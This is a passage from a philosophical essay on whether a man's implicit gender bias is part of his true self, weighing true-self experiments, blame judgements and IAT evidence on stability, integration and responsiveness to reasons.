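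Their third experiment bears directly on Frank. Some participants read about Mark, a Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Others read about a Mark who believes that homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. Participants tended to choose whichever side they approved of as Mark's true self. If they had thought that the true self consisted of considered beliefs, they would have chosen the belief in both stories, and if they had thought it consisted of gut feelings, they would have chosen the feeling in both.

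Like Frank, the second Mark has an egalitarian belief and a contrary feeling. Most readers probably sympathise with Frank's belief in equality, which may be why "that isn't who I am" sounds plausible when he says it. A different man might sincerely believe that women are unfit for senior posts, yet find himself trusting and hiring them whenever he reads their reports. Many of the same readers would say that this trust shows what he is really like, so they would be judging Frank by his considered belief and this man by his unreflective response.

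Judgements of blame also vary with how the bias is described. Daryl Cameron, Keith Payne and Joshua Knobe (2010) had people read about someone who discriminates because of an implicit racial bias. Participants held him less responsible when the bias was described as unconscious than when it was described as automatic and hard to control. So Frank's colleagues may be more likely to excuse him if they have heard implicit bias described as unconscious, but the research on awareness makes that description doubtful.

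These experiments weaken a common kind of argument for both views, though they do not show that there is no fact about what belongs to a person. Our reluctance to identify Frank with his bias gives little support to the endorsement view, and our readiness to identify Huck with his kindness gives little support to the whole-self view, because moral approval would produce both reactions. Both views need other support, such as evidence that they give consistent answers about good and bad states.

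### What would make the attitude Frank's own

A more neutral approach is to first decide what makes an attitude someone's own, then apply the same test to Frank's bias and his belief in equality. Based on the arguments so far, stability, integration and sensitivity to reasons are plausible criteria.

To be stable, Frank's attitude must keep producing the same kind of reaction in similar circumstances over months or years, though his IAT score may vary from week to week. The evidence moderately favours stability. Corrected for measurement error, scores seem fairly stable over a month or two, and the effects of Lai's nine procedures wore off within days, as though people were returning to where they had started. But constant surroundings could produce that return as easily as a lasting attitude could. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people who move to very different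 workplaces and measure how much of their bias persists.

An integrated bias would affect much more than Frank's hiring, including whose advice he takes, what he expects of his daughter, and how he explains a woman's success. The evidence that implicit biases are integrated in this way is weak. Different implicit measures agree poorly with one another, and they add little to self-reports in predicting discrimination. Rahmani Azad and colleagues offer better support for integration. They found that the traits participants openly associated with men or women tended to be those on which their IAT scores were most stereotypical, with an average within-person correlation of 0.52. Implicit stereotypes are evidently connected to what people consciously think, although participants may have been reporting stereotypes they knew about but did not accept.

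The evidence is mixed on whether non-conscious attitudes respond to reasons. People's attitude to Francis West changed with what they learned, but their attitudes to the invented tribes mostly did not. West was a stranger participants had just read about, so it is hard to say what the result implies for a stereotype Frank has absorbed over a lifetime. If years under an excellent female manager made him doubt other women's work less, the bias would be behaving like a mistaken opinion. If he decided she was an exception, that would not show that the bias was a mere reflex, because people often protect opinions they are attached to this way. It would look more like a reflex if he came to think highly of women managers, her included, and still felt the same doubt at every report by a woman.
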